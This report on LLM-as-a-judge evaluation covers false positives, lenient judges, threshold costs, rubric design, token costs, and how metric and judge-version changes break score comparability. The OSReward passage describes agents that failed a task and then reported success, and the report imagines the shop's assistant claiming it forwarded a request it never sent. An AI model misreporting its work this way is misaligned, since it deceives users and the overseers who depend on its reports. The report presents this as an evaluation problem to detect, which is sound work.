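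About 35% of the TRIVIA+ answers are faulty, far more than most businesses would tolerate. The plain judge had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.82, so it wrongly flagged about 29% of the good answers. If it performed the same way on the shop's replies, with 2% of them faulty, only about 5% of its flags would be right.

Some false positives in these benchmarks come from errors in the labels. When annotators rechecked 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of passages marked as faulty rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then rechecked the full test set and found 1.68 times as many faulty cases as before. The plain judge's precision of 0.48 on RAGTruth is based on the original labels, so many of its apparent false positives may have been correct.

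Yu and colleagues relabelled a test set and used it to compare Vectara's entailment checker, HHEM, with their own method, which splits an answer into claims and flags the answer if any claim fails. HHEM had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.61, while the claim-by-claim method had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.92. HHEM scored each answer as a whole, so it could miss one false claim among several true ones. The comparison may favour the claim-by-claim method because Yu and colleagues also did the relabelling, after a language model had picked which answers to recheck.

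Sardana and Mueller (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, compared five detectors on six datasets. They did the study for Cleanlab, which sells one of the detectors, the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). The other four were a plain judge, HHEM, and two language models trained for evaluation, Prometheus and Lynx. TLM was first or among the leaders on every dataset. The plain judge, which also used GPT-4o-mini, was among the leaders on both financial datasets, and Prometheus was among the leaders on medical questions from PubMed. Only TLM and the plain judge were of much use on questions that required counting and arithmetic.

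The labels in that study marked whether an answer was correct, which puts HHEM at a disadvantage because it measures whether the source supports the answer. The study also reports AUROC instead of false-positive rates. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a worse score than a randomly chosen right one. It doesn't show how many false positives a detector produces, because that depends on where the developer sets the cut-off.

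### Lenient judges and missed faults

Judge models often approve faulty work. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of model-written feedback on students' buggy Python programs. Most of the judges approved over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how often a judge approves invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that approves 96% of the valid items and catches 25% of the invalid ones is right about 91% of the time, which is less than the 92.5% it would score by approving everything. The strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but wrongly rejected 16% of the valid feedback.

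*OSReward* (2026) found the same tendency in judges of agents that operate a computer. Wrongly passed runs outnumbered wrongly failed ones by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The judges relied more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they tended to believe an agent that failed and then reported success. A judge of the shop's assistant could make a similar mistake if the assistant wrote "I've sent your request to a colleague" without sending it.

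More detailed instructions can make a judge less lenient. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that covers many academic subjects. Judge models then compared each answer with the correct one and marked it right or wrong. Ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort made 60 judge designs, with an average accuracy of 96.5%. The table gives approximate totals for the 12,000 verdicts made with each prompt, which follow from the published error counts and shares. (Vaugrante and Hagendorff call a wrongly passed answer a false positive, but here it is a miss.)

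| Prompt | Accuracy | False positives | Misses | Misses as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instruction | 96.6% | 76 | 330 | 81.3% |
| More guidance and four examples | 96.8% | 103 | 283 | 73.3% |
| Detailed rules, steps and more examples | 96.0% | 226 | 249 | 52.4% |

The most detailed prompt prevented about 81 misses but added 150 false positives compared with the minimal prompt. One likely reason for the added false positives is the detailed prompt's rule that a single critical error makes the whole response wrong, even if the final answer looks plausible. Under this rule, the judge checks the reasoning as well as the result and can reject a response over a perceived error in either.

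The choice of judge model mattered even more. Misses made up 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors but 41% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured the answers because another Gemini model wrote them. Reasoning effort made almost no difference.

These accuracy figures may be too high. For 553 of the 600 questions, the researchers treated a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on it, so a mistake shared by nearly all the judges counted as correct. They decided only the other 47 by hand, and the judges were right just 64% of the time on those.

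### Choosing a threshold

Many detectors return a number, and the developer chooses a cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more faults but flags more good answers. Two tests of SelfCheckGPT on RAGTruth got very different results. Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1, which combines precision and recall. The detector flagged about three quarters of all answers, with a precision of 0.21 and a recall of 0.92. Yu and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 and got a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.17. They also used a different version of the detector and corrected labels, so the cut-off explains only part of the difference.

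No cut-off works well if good and faulty answers get similar scores. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) set a detector based on embeddings to catch about 95% of faults. The detector raised no false positives on the Natural Questions dataset, but it wrongly flagged 88% of good answers on RAGTruth and 100% on HaluEval.

A pass/fail judge has no cut-off to adjust, but changing its prompt can have a similar effect, as the detailed prompts showed. Evaluators can also run several judges and choose how many must object before an output fails. MagicSchool had too many false positives, so it flagged an output only if every run failed it. Jain and colleagues had too many misses, so they rejected feedback if at least 4 of their 14 judges objected. That rule caught 31% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19% for a simple majority, and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback.

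The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose it costs R to have a person review a reply and M to let a faulty one through, and that the person always recognises a fault. If the probability that the reply is faulty is p, a review is worthwhile when

p × M > R, or p > R / M

If a review costs the shop $1 and a false promise costs it $50, reviewing a reply saves money on average when the reply has more than a 2% chance of containing a false promise. The check from the first example is therefore well worth using, even though only 27% of its flags are correct. If the fault is a slightly curt tone that costs $2 in goodwill, more than half of the flags must be correct to justify the reviews, so a check with the same precision would waste money.

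## How much work and money does each take?

A custom criterion takes much more work to set up than a fixed metric, but it often costs no more to run. Most of the extra work is reading outputs to find out what goes wrong. A verdict from a judge model can cost well under a cent, so paying people to read, label and review outputs may easily cost more than the model.

### The work behind a custom criterion

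hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, describes this work in detail. For the shop it would go roughly like this:

1. Someone who knows the business reads about 100 varied conversations and notes anything that seems wrong. They read at least the first 30 without suggestions from a model, which could bias their judgment.
2. They group the notes into named faults, such as "refused a refund without offering an agent", and count how often each one occurs.
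3. The shop fixes whatever is easy to fix. If the assistant's instructions never mentioned human agents, adding the rule may solve the problem without any judge.
4. For a fault that persists, they write a criterion and label 100 to 200 replies as passing or failing it.
5. A developer runs the judge on some of these replies, reads the ones where it disagrees with the labels, and revises the prompt. The developer keeps the other labels for a final test.

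Suppose reading a conversation or labelling a reply takes two minutes and the reader earns $30 an hour, so each one costs $1. Reading 100 conversations and labelling another 150 replies then takes a little over eight hours and costs $250. A second criterion should cost less, because the first reading covers every kind of fault and some of the labels may be reusable.

The guide recommends reading 10 to 20 conversations a week after launch, and at least 100 new ones in each full review, typically every two to four weeks. Its authors spent 60% to 80% of development time on their projects on error analysis and evaluation, mostly on understanding failures. This figure is based on their experience, not measured, and they sell a course on the subject. Much of that time goes into finding bugs that a team would want to fix anyway, so not all of it is extra work for the judge.

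Some faults can be detected without a judge model. If the shop's assistant always offers an agent by including a particular link, a few lines of code can check for that link. This check costs almost nothing to run and needs only a few test cases.

### Criteria change during grading

The shop can't skip the reading by writing a complete criterion in advance. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) describe running into this problem in *Who Validates the Validators?*, where they tested EvalGen, their tool for helping developers write checks. In EvalGen, a language model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as a judge prompt. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the version of each check that best matches these marks.

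Shankar and colleagues used Twitter to recruit nine practitioners who had experience building products on language models. They asked the participants to check GPT-3.5 Turbo's work on 100 tweets. The model had to extract up to three well-known people or things from each tweet and describe them in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to put together a set of checks while thinking aloud, followed by a short interview.

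Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of fault, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. Another hadn't thought about whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

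People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out what their criteria are by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". It adds labelling work, because early grades may no longer match the final criteria. Several participants in their study went back to change earlier grades, while another twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier ones.

The same could happen to the shop's human-agent rule. A manager might at first pass refusals that end "Contact us if you need anything else", then start failing such replies after reading a few conversations in which the customer couldn't find the contact page. The manager would have to regrade the earlier replies.

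The study was small, and 40 minutes is too short to show whether criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they do, because participants adapted their criteria to the model's outputs, and a new model or prompt will produce different outputs. Shankar also helped teach the course behind the hamel.dev guide, so the guide's similar advice isn't independent support.

### Do longer prompts repay the effort?

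Early evidence suggested that a detailed rubric adds little. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared judge prompts with different amounts of instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.468 when the prompt only named the criterion and at 0.469 when it included the full rubric. Naming the criterion may be enough for common qualities such as coherence, but a rule like the shop's has to be spelled out. In later tests by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, more detail improved ratings of toxicity but not of sentiment.

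Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested specific rubric edits in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They used school essays with human scores, and 250 model answers that experts had scored for how well they followed instructions. The experts gave each answer an overall score and answered yes-or-no questions about its parts. The table shows Kendall rank correlations between the LLM judge's scores and the human scores before and after each edit. The essay figures are for one of three writing tasks.

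| Change | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following: a separate request for each yes-or-no question, instead of one for all | 0.167 → 0.464 | 0.166 → 0.445 |
| Word choice in essays: a separate request for each quality, instead of one for all | 0.439 → 0.452 | 0.527 → 0.547 |
| Word choice in essays: context and three examples added to the separate requests | 0.452 → 0.554 | 0.547 → 0.507 |
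| Overall essay score: three examples instead of the full set | 0.437 → 0.387 | 0.576 → 0.571 |

The largest improvement came from putting the yes-or-no questions in separate requests, which took no extra writing. When one request contained all the questions, the models leaned heavily towards "yes", and separating them reduced this tendency. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark of 3,486 judgments on single rubric items, also found that judging one item at a time works better than judging a whole checklist. Separate requests mean more calls to the judge model, and they don't always help. GPT-4o graded the content of some essays better in a single request. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

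Examples were worth adding for GPT-4o on essays but had mixed effects on Llama. A few may be enough, since cutting the full sets of 10 to 18 scored essays to three changed the correlation by no more than 0.015 on the other two writing tasks. Examples also need to match the question. For the yes-or-no questions on instruction following, examples taken from other instructions made almost no difference to GPT-4o and slightly lowered Llama's correlation.

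Adding general advice to a prompt can lower a model's pass rate. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested the effect of appending a set of generic rules to the prompts of two small models, using prompts for applications rather than judges. When one of the models, Qwen 2.5, had to answer questions from source text and cite it, the rules cut its passes from 26 out of 30 to 9. On a task that required extracting data in a strict format, the same rules raised its passes from 4 out of 30 to 22. The checks covered only citation markers and expected words, so the drop doesn't show that the answers became less true. But editing a judge prompt could have similar side effects, and the only way to find out is to rerun the judge on labelled replies after each edit.

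### Can a model do the writing?

Language models are good at suggesting criteria. Eight of the nine participants in the EvalGen study were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions reflected what they wanted, and one said the suggestions cured "writer's block". Participants still deleted some suggestions and usually added one or two criteria of their own.

Leaving the choice of criteria to a model gave worse results in one of two tests. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic system that chooses its own criteria. In one test, summaries of 84 calls between doctors and patients had to leave out personal details. In the other, descriptions of 100 Amazon products had to leave out bad reviews. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and gave it 16 graded outputs per test, while SPADE received grades for all the outputs.

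| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Faulty outputs caught | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| Good outputs wrongly failed | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

SPADE wrote code that searched the product descriptions for phrases such as "never order" to detect bad reviews. EvalGen used a judge prompt that required the description to be entirely positive. Neither system produced checks that a business could rely on. Even EvalGen's checks missed two thirds of the faulty medical summaries and failed 39% of the good product descriptions. The models dated from early 2024, and current ones would probably write better checks.

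Writing a separate rubric for every prompt is much more work, so automating it would save more. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) used Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to write rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations. A judge model then scored physician-written answers twice, once with the generated rubrics and once with the physicians' own.

| Rubrics written by | Rank correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics | Average score |
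|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B without examples | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-14B with 20 random examples | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-14B with rubrics from 20 similar conversations | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Physicians | 1 | 0.37 |

A published example suggests one reason for the negative average. A woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. Without example rubrics, the model wrote ten items, and the five with negative points all describe good behaviour. One deducts 4 points from a response that "does not downplay the urgency of complications". Taken literally, a response that did everything right would earn 17 points and lose 17. When given rubrics from similar conversations, the model made this mistake in only one of its five negative items.

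Physicians had to write those similar rubrics first. A smaller collection can still help. On a set of about 100 research questions, rubrics from similar questions also brought the model's rubrics somewhat closer to the human ones. But a team can't use this method until it has some rubrics to retrieve.

Another approach is to have a model repair an existing rubric. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) did this without human labels. They identified the parts of a rubric on which five current judge models disagreed most, then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite those parts. On 400 news summaries, agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their combined scores came no closer to expert ratings. The rank correlation was 0.50 before and 0.49 after, a difference that could easily be chance. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of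 agreement clearly improved.

Han and Kim point out that without human labels, the editing model has no way to determine which reading of an unclear passage people had in mind. For example, judges might disagree on whether "You can contact us any time" counts as offering an agent. A model could make the judges agree by rewriting the shop's rule either way, but only the manager knows which answer is right. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to find the unclear passages and a small set of human labels to decide what they should mean.

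Programs such as GEPA tune a judge prompt automatically by trying many versions and measuring which agrees best with people's labels. The advice on hamel.dev is to read some of the disagreements before using such a program, since the cause may be a wrong label or missing material, and rewording the prompt won't fix either. Tuning also can't discover a fault that nobody has labelled. Even a small number of good labels can help a lot, as the 36 labelled security reports did in the experiments by Asgari and colleagues.

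### What a fixed metric saves

With a fixed metric, the shop can skip the first reading and doesn't have to write criteria, but it still has to supply the inputs. Faithfulness requires a record of the text that the assistant retrieved for each reply, answer relevance requires an embedding model, and BLEU and ROUGE require reference answers, which someone has to write. The shop must also choose a pass mark and a judge model.

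A shop that uses a fixed metric also needs labels if it wants to know whether the metric's flags are right. In the example above, the 150 labels cost $150 of the $250, so a fixed metric would save the other $100 plus the time spent writing and revising the criterion. A shop that skips the labels saves the full $250, but it might then adopt a metric like the one in Mohammadi's pilot, which flagged every reply.

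hamel.dev goes further and argues that generic metrics waste time and create false confidence when developers use them to measure quality. This seems too sweeping for faithfulness. If the shop's worry is invented promises, the ready-made definition is close to what it wants, and the library's developers have already worked out how to apply it. The guide does accept generic metrics as a way to find conversations worth reading. For that purpose the shop needs neither a pass mark nor labels, because it can sort the replies by score and start with the worst.

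Fixed metrics also need upkeep when the supplier changes something. The closure of Perspective API, for example, forces its users to find a replacement and choose new cut-offs.

### What a verdict costs

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, usually with a higher price for output than for input. The cost of a check is

cost = N × (I × p + O × q) / 1,000,000

where N is the number of answers, I and O are the input and output tokens used per answer, and p and q are the prices per million input and output tokens. If a check makes several calls for each answer, I and O are the totals over all of them.

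Suppose the shop grades 10,000 replies with one criterion. Each call uses 3,000 input tokens, mostly retrieved policy text, and 300 output tokens for an explanation and a verdict. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the input costs $30 and the output $15, for a total of $45. Rerunning the judge on 150 labelled replies after changing its prompt costs 68 cents.

The next table applies the same prices to other checks. It assumes that 2,500 of the 3,000 input tokens are policy text, which some calls don't need.

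| Check | Calls per reply | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost for 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom criterion that needs the policy | 1 | 3,000 | 300 | $45 |
| The human-agent rule, which doesn't | 1 | 500 | 300 | $20 |
| Ragas faithfulness | 2 | 3,500 | 600 | $65 |
| Ragas answer relevance, with three separate requests | 3 | 1,500 | 150 | $22.50, plus embeddings |
| Rubric with 12 items, one call for each | 12 | 36,000 | 3,600 | $540 |
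| The same rubric in one call | 1 | 3,300 | 3,600 | $213 |

The cost of a check depends mostly on the number of model calls and the amount of text in each, and little on whether the check is custom or fixed. Ragas faithfulness costs more than a single criterion because it takes two calls, but a custom check that worked the same way would cost the same. Rubrics with many items are expensive, particularly when each item gets a separate call. Scoring items separately agreed better with people's judgments in most of the tests by Huynh and colleagues.

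Han and Kim sent 129,770 requests to five judge models, from small ones to Claude Opus 5.5, for $236.69, or about 0.18 cents per request. The price was low because most of the prompts asked only for a score and because the researchers used the discounts that providers offer for batches of work that can wait. The whole run took almost 24 hours, so this discount is no use for checking a reply before a customer sees it.

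Leaving out the explanation would reduce the shop's bill from $45 to about $30. The evidence on whether this harms accuracy is mixed. *RubricEval* found that explicit reasoning made judges more accurate. But Han and Kim found that judges agreed with physicians less when given HealthBench's official grading prompt, which asks for an explanation first, than when given a prompt that asked only for a score, though the two prompts also differed in other ways. Some models reason before they answer even if the prompt doesn't ask for it, and this reasoning counts as output. In a trial by Han and Kim, it used up Claude Opus 5.5's output limit and cut off 9 of 90 answers.

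Using several providers adds setup work. One provider's batch service did not apply the required answer format in any of Han and Kim's 20 test requests, although the same setting worked for requests sent one at a time. Before the main run, the researchers tested every judge on 30 made-up examples with obvious answers. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed a negatively worded criterion but then recorded a pass.

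### Small checkers, panels and people

A small trained checker can be far cheaper than a judge model. The MiniCheck paper reported in 2024 that its checker came close to GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost. GPT-4 was expensive by later standards, so the saving over a cheap current judge model will be smaller. The shop would also need someone to install and maintain the checker. At 10,000 replies a month, the Ragas faithfulness check costs $65, so replacing it would hardly justify a day of a developer's time. At a million replies a month it costs $6,500, and a small checker becomes attractive if it's accurate enough on the shop's own replies.

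For other criteria, hamel.dev recommends developing the prompt with a powerful judge model, then trying cheaper models and measuring how much accuracy they lose. The shop could also judge only a random sample of replies. Judging 1,000 would cost $4.50 and give a reasonable estimate of how often the assistant breaks a rule, but would miss most of the individual faults.

Using a panel multiplies the cost by the number of judges. At the average price Han and Kim paid, five verdicts on each of 10,000 replies would cost about $91. Three judges may be enough, based on Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity experiment.

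Human grading costs much more than grading with a judge model. Commey gives rough ranges of $1,000 or more per 1,000 outputs for people and $10 to $50 for a judge model. These ranges summarize earlier studies and aren't measurements. The judge model range looks high for short, single verdicts, which cost Han and Kim less than $2 per 1,000. At $1 per reply, human grading would cost the shop $10,000 for the same replies that the judge model grades for $45.

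People still have to review what the judge flags. In the earlier example, a check run on 10,000 replies raised 670 flags, of which 490 were false positives. At $1 each, reviewing the flags costs $670, about 15 times the cost of running the judge. Halving the false positives would save $245, while halving the price of the judge would save $22.50.

One way to reduce the reviewing is to have a stronger model recheck the flags first, much as MagicSchool had a second model recheck its judges' fails. Staged checks of this kind cost

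cost = N × (c₁ + f × c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs per reply of the cheap and the strong judge, and f is the share of replies that the cheap judge flags. Suppose the strong judge costs five times as much, or $225 for all 10,000 replies. Rechecking only the 670 flags adds $15, for a total of $60.

The saving lets some faults through, because the strong judge never reads the faulty replies that the cheap judge missed. The table below assumes that the strong judge catches 95% of the faulty replies it reads and clears 80% of the cheap judge's false positives. It wrongly flags 2% of the good replies when it runs alone on every reply. As before, 200 replies are faulty, a review costs $1, and the reviewer always recognises a fault. A missed fault costs $50 if it's a false promise and $2 if it's a slightly curt tone.

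| | Judge fees | Flags to review | Faults missed | Total cost at $50 per miss | Total cost at $2 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | 0 | 200 | $10,000 | $400 |
| Cheap judge only | $45 | 670 | 20 | $1,715 | $755 |
| Cheap judge, then strong judge on its flags | $60 | 269 | 29 | $1,779 | $387 |
| Strong judge only | $225 | 386 | 10 | $1,111 | $631 |

For false promises, the strong judge is the best choice despite having the highest fees, because each fault it catches saves $50. Rechecking the flags is slightly worse, since the nine faults it wrongly clears cost more than the reviewing it saves. For a curt tone, rechecking is the only option that beats having no check, and only by $13.

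## Do scores stay comparable over time and between teams?

A fixed metric can keep its name for years while the calculation or model behind it changes. This weakens the main argument for fixed metrics, that their scores are comparable. Two teams that both report toxicity or faithfulness seem to be measuring the same thing, whereas two teams that write their own criteria clearly aren't. The argument holds for formulas, because a given BLEU program will score the same texts and references identically in ten years. It is much weaker for metrics that depend on a model, especially one that another company runs.

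### Perspective API

Jigsaw's free toxicity classifier became the usual measure of toxicity in research. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other detectors, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques. Its popularity attracted more users because researchers couldn't compare results from other tools with earlier papers.

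But Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers, a full list of changes or access to old versions. It announced some updates in an online group and warned that it couldn't announce them all.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them in a toxic way. The dataset's creators had scored the openings with Perspective by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, the number above the 0.5 toxicity cut-off had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676.

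Many of the changes were improvements, but old scores still can't be compared with those from the better classifier. For example, the opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" went from 0.84 to 0.11, and some openings containing obscene insults went from low scores to high ones.

The HELM benchmark ranked language models using toxicity scores made at different times, because it scored each model's output when it added the model and then kept that score. In April 2023, less than six months after HELM's launch, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output of all 37 models. The share of output rated toxic changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, although its output was the same.

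Jigsaw will now close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another one. After that date, nobody will be able to rescore old output with Perspective or add a new model to a ranking based on its scores.

Hartmann and colleagues also describe comparability problems that existed before the closure. Researchers often didn't report the cut-off scores they used to label text "toxic" or "not toxic", so two studies that used Perspective may have counted different things as toxic. Scores also differed between languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Some developers used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model. A model trained on text filtered by Perspective is likely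 to get good scores from Perspective, even where the classifier is wrong.

To preserve a record of Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues collected them for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026. They released the scores with identifiers for finding the texts in the original datasets. Because Perspective has no public version number, they recorded the time of each request. Developers of a new classifier can run it on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the scores only for such historical comparisons, and advise using human labels or well-calibrated open classifiers for new evaluations.

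### One name, several calculations

Different libraries can use the same name for metrics they define differently. Ragas counts a claim as faithful if the retrieved text supports it, while DeepEval counts it as faithful if the text doesn't contradict it. Google Cloud gives the whole answer a 0 if any sentence is unsupported or contradicted.

The next table applies the three definitions to the shop's earlier reply, with its four supported claims and its unsupported promise of free postage. It assumes that the judge models make no mistakes and split the reply into the same claims.

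| Reply | Ragas | DeepEval | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four supported claims | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| The same claims and "Return postage is free" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The four claims, but with 60 days instead of 30 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

A team that reports 1.00 may therefore have an assistant that invents promises, while a team with a lower score may only be using a stricter library. Scores differ most between libraries when the source is empty. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, answers written without retrieved text did very well on DeepEval's metric, but they would score 0 with the Ragas formula. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a different faithfulness metric, a five-level rating of how well a response fits the conversation so far.

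Answer relevance varies in the same way. DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy* is the share of an answer's statements that are relevant. The Super Bowl answer that scored 0.917 in Ragas contains one statement, which is relevant, so it would presumably score 1.0 in DeepEval.

Even within one library, a setting can change how a metric is defined. DeepEval now lets users replace the language model with Jev, a model that answers fixed questions with probabilities. In this mode, Jev rates whether the source supports every claim (weight 2), whether the answer avoids contradicting the source (weight 1) and how much of the answer is grounded in the source (weight 1). If Jev rates the reply containing the postage promise at 0, 1 and 0.8 on these questions, the score is (2 × 0 + 1 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.45, below the default pass mark of 0.5. The same reply scores 1.00 in the default mode.

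### A new judge under the same prompt

Libraries also change the default judge model. An older copy of the documentation from Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, lists a GPT-4 model from January 2024 as the default judge for the faithfulness metric, and the current default is GPT-5.4. A team that never chose a judge model could have switched from one to the other just by updating the library.

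Levy and colleagues tested how much faithfulness scores depend on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 scored answers that Ragas had already scored with GPT-5.1, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.44. Opus chose from five levels instead of counting claims, so the scoring method differed as well as the model. Levy and colleagues reported differences and rankings instead of absolute scores.

Two other studies kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model. Neither used a library's metric, but scores from any preset prompt can shift in the same way when the model changes. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. Their scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. Two judges' scores therefore aren't interchangeable just because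 both correlate well with human scores. The study also compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted in all five, by up to 133 points.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked at individual items as well as averages. They had successive versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals, then checked how many of the top 30% changed. Some of this turnover is random, since a judge can also choose different proposals when the same version runs twice. The last column shows how much the new version added. (SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.)

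| Change of judge | Average score | Top 30% that changed | Change beyond a rerun of the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD higher | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD lower | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD higher | 59% | 14 points |

An average score can hide most of the change between model versions. Gemma's average barely moved, and the small drop could be chance, but the new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so a developer who read a few explanations might not have noticed the problem. The same model could still tell good from bad on code reviews.

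### Custom criteria

A custom criterion's scores also depend on the judge model, and its owner can change the wording. Scores are therefore comparable only if the criterion, the rest of the prompt and the model all stay the same. People tend to revise their criteria as they grade, so a new criterion may go through several versions in its first weeks.

Suppose that in January the shop's judge passes 90% of the replies that refuse a refund. In February the manager decides that pointing customers to the help page no longer counts as offering an agent. If the pass rate in March is 80%, the shop can't tell from these two figures whether the assistant got worse.

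Small wording changes in a judge's prompt can also affect comparability. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on distinguishing changes in a judge from changes in the system it grades, includes a deliberately harsher prompt among its test cases. The prompt keeps the same 0-to-4 scale but adds instructions to reserve 4 for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. A chart of the scores would not show that the standard had changed.

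A new judge can also change the result of a comparison between two systems graded at the same time. In Mohammadi's pilot, one model led another by 0.10 on a custom score when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, that model trailed by 0.02, effectively a tie. The original lead was already fragile, since it was only just statistically significant.

Scores on custom criteria can be comparable between teams if the teams share the criteria. HealthBench's rubrics are custom criteria, but they are published, so anyone can run them. The results still depend on the judge model and on details such as how the scoring program treats negative scores. Teams also need to use the same test questions, whether they use custom criteria or fixed metrics. A shop whose customers mostly ask about opening hours will probably score higher on faithfulness than one whose customers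 dispute refunds, even if both use identical software.

### Keeping scores comparable

The simplest precaution is to pin the metric's version. Google Cloud numbers the versions of its ready-made metrics and runs the latest by default, but users can request an older one. In version 1 of its safety metric, a score of 1 means that the response is safe, but in version 3 it means that the response violates a policy, and the list of policies is different. A dashboard that switched versions automatically could go from 99% to 1% without any change in the assistant. The newest versions also aren't available in every region, so a company with offices in different regions may need to pin an older version in both to get comparable scores.

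A team has to number the versions of a custom criterion itself. The team should record the full prompt, the exact judge model, the settings and the pass mark with every batch of scores.

Pinning a model version works only while that version is available. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4, which had scored the Brazilian essays but not yet the English ones. Teams can avoid this risk by downloading a model and running it themselves. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear versions for this reason, and warn that the model behind the "latest" label in OpenAI's moderation service can change.

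Stored outputs let a team recover from a change. If the shop kept its January replies, it can regrade them with the new criterion.

| | Old criterion | New criterion |
|---|---|---|
| January replies | 90% | 78% |
| March replies | not graded | 80% |

The stricter wording lowered the January pass rate by 12 points, and the assistant then improved by 2 points. At the earlier prices, regrading 10,000 replies for this rule would cost $20. To regrade faithfulness, the shop must also store the text the assistant retrieved, because the policy page may have changed since then.

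The shop can catch changes in its judge's standard early by rerunning the judge on the same 150 labelled replies whenever the prompt, the model or the library changes. It should first run the old judge twice to see how many verdicts change by chance. If 3 verdicts differ between those runs and 20 differ after an update, the update has probably changed the standard. The labels then help to show which version is closer to what the manager wants.

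A small set is sometimes enough. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five shifts, though detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a control set every time a model is added to a benchmark like HELM, and rescoring all the earlier models if the control scores have changed.

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls to decide what to do about a new version:

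1. If more than half of the examples get the same score, or the judge barely separates good examples from bad ones, don't use it.
2. If the examples change order more than they do when one version runs twice, regrade the stored outputs or keep the old judge.
3. If only the general level of the scores has moved, convert the new scores to the old scale.

Converting scores can work well for averages. Sunkavalli used essays with human scores to correct each judge, which shrank a false drop of 133 points between two groups of essays to 0.1. Disagreements about individual essays remained after the correction. No single conversion would repair a change like Gemma's, where scores for weak and strong proposals moved in opposite directions.

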